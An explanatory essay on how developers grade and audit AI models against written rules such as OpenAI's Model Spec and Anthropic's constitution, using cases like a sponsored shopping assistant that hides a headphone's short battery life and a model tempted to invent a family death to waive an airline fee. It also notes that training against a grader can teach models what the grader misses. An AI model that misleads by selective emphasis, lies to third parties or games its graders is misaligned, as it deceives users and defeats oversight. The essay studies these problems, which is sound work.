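To train a model on a rule such as "Respect the user's agency", a developer needs a way to grade replies against it. A common method is to give a second model the rule and two replies, and ask which reply complies better. Training then makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Another method is to have the model criticise its own draft against the rule and rewrite it, then train the model on the rewrite. Anthropic used both methods in Constitutional AI, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares with OpenAI's latest revision of its guidelines.

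In either case, the model learns the rule as the grader interprets it. To decide whether an answer about a product is honest, for example, the grader has to judge which omitted facts mattered and what the user would have wanted to know. If the grader thinks that only false statements are dishonest, training will permit true but misleading statements, even if the written rule forbids them.

The grader also has to settle conflicts between rules. In the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits both have set. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company does not want models deciding which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. The Spec's preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the rules, but doing so still requires interpretation.

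Developers can use the same kind of grader for an audit. In March 2026 OpenAI published a set of tests for how well models follow its Spec, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, using more than 100 statements about how models should behave. For each statement, it generated prompts to bring out the relevant behaviour, collected the replies and had models judge whether the replies complied. It found gaps of up to 20% in the consistency between a developer's text, its models' replies and its own models' judgements.

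These gaps are large for rules that the developers wrote themselves, but they don't measure how often models manipulate people, because the statements cover many kinds of behaviour. The models tested also included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. A gap can also mean that the judge misapplied the rule. If a developer's model and judge make the same mistakes, the judge will miss violations and the measured gap will be too small. The 57.3% accuracy of Google DeepMind's judge on hard cases is more informative about manipulation.

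### The seller behind the assistant

Suppose someone asks a shopping assistant for headphones to use on long flights. The user doesn't know that a manufacturer is paying for the assistant, or that the developer has instructed it to promote one model. The assistant truthfully praises the headphones' noise cancelling, comfort and current discount, but does not mention that the battery lasts four hours. The user buys them for €150.

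Under the AI Act, this could well count as a deceptive technique. The Commission notes a Court of Justice finding that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques also include misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. Lawful persuasion should be open about its objective, but the assistant is not, and an average traveller would want to know about the battery. However, losing €150 on unsuitable headphones is unlikely to be significant harm, so Article 5 probably does not prohibit the sale, though other EU law on misleading commercial practices may.

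If the product were a risky investment and the user put in their life savings, the same selective presentation could be illegal under Article 5 because the stakes would be higher, even though the method would be no more manipulative.

The answer is different under Anthropic's constitution, which doesn't require significant harm. It forbids selective emphasis that creates a false impression, even if every statement is true. But it does allow Claude to leave out some information when a business has reasons not to share it, so a grader has to decide whether not mentioning the battery is a permitted omission or misleading emphasis. That is fairly easy here because the user asked about long flights, and recommending headphones for long flights implies that they will last for one. If the user had asked only which headphones sound best, not mentioning the battery would be much easier to defend.

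The Model Spec is harder to apply. Models should be objective by default, but according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), developers as well as users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective. The developer has arguably done so. A grader who gives most weight to that permission could pass the reply, but one who gives more weight to transparency and the user's ability to choose would fail it, because the user doesn't know the reply is slanted and so can't allow for it. The Supreme Court example doesn't settle the matter, since it concerns a model that slants its answers based on what it knows about the user, whereas here the slant comes from the developer.

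### Covering cases nobody listed

Written rules can apply to situations nobody foresaw when writing them. In another of the Model Spec's examples, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service says the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. Clubic reports that the model must not invent a death in the family, and should instead admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. A penalty based on the user's beliefs would miss this lie, because the person deceived works for the airline. A general honesty rule covers it without anyone having to add the airline's staff to a causal model.

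Prose can also make distinctions that are awkward to put into a formula. Suppose a user has asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. The model should check first, then order the cake if they confirm the exception. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should just order them. A formal objective would have to specify which of the user's preferences counts at each moment, which is the problem Charlie and Derek posed earlier. The written rule depends on the model inferring why the user made the request.

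People outside the company can also argue with such a rule. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, for instance by making an earlier instruction hard to override. Anyone who has struggled with temptation can form a view on that, but few people could judge the weights in a penalty function.

However, nobody can verify that a model follows a rule of this kind in every case. In the war game, a program could check every setting. There is no complete list of cases for "facilitate human agency", so a developer can only test samples, which easily miss rare violations.

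Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its new examples do little to narrow its interpretation, because the answers are already obvious. These examples have several independent reasons for the same verdict, so a model cannot learn from them which reason should prevail in a difficult case. The headphone sale is a difficult case because the developer's permission and the user's ignorance support different verdicts.

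Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, CNA reports. Training against a grader can bring the models' behavior closer to the Spec, but it can also teach them what the grader fails to detect.

A model with discretion to look past a user's words to their deeper wishes could manipulate them and count this as help. The Model Spec warns that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what they "really" want. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model may point out that they might regret it, but the decision remains theirs. A grader can at least check from the transcript whether the model raised the concern openly or softened the email without telling the user.
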